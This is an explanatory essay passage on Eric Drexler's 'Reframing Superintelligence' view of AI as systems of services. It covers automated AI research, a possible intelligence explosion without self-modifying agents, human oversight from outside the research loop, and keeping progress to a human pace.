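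Drexler was right that AI research could speed up without a single machine redesigning itself. At companies such as Anthropic, many AI agents and people now work together to build the next model. He was less right about specialisation. One general model can translate, write software and play unfamiliar games, and companies sell it as an agent, though Drexler had argued that general agents would offer "no compelling value" over a collection of services. In a later update, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, he applied his framework to large language models and again described general intelligence as something that systems of services could have together.

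This may not be a pace humans can follow. In a 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler called it the short path to superintelligence, not a slow alternative. Shah (2019), in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes automated development as leading to an intelligence explosion even before anyone builds a single general agent. That process is recursive self-improvement, even though no individual system modifies itself.

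People would also stop doing most of the research. In 2019 Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come", but he thought people could eventually guide and monitor AI research from outside its central loop without slowing it. Testing each service would help them check whether it worked, but they might not understand how AI systems had developed it.

Drexler separates basic AI research, which he thinks can safely run very fast, from uses of AI in the world, which raise other concerns. He expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority, because in strategic planning a good decision matters more than a quick one. If so, institutions could adopt new AI services at their own speed, though Drexler also warns that such services could empower people who want to do harm.

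A society could keep progress closer to a human pace by using AI services everywhere except in AI development. People would then have to continue to improve the AI tools themselves.
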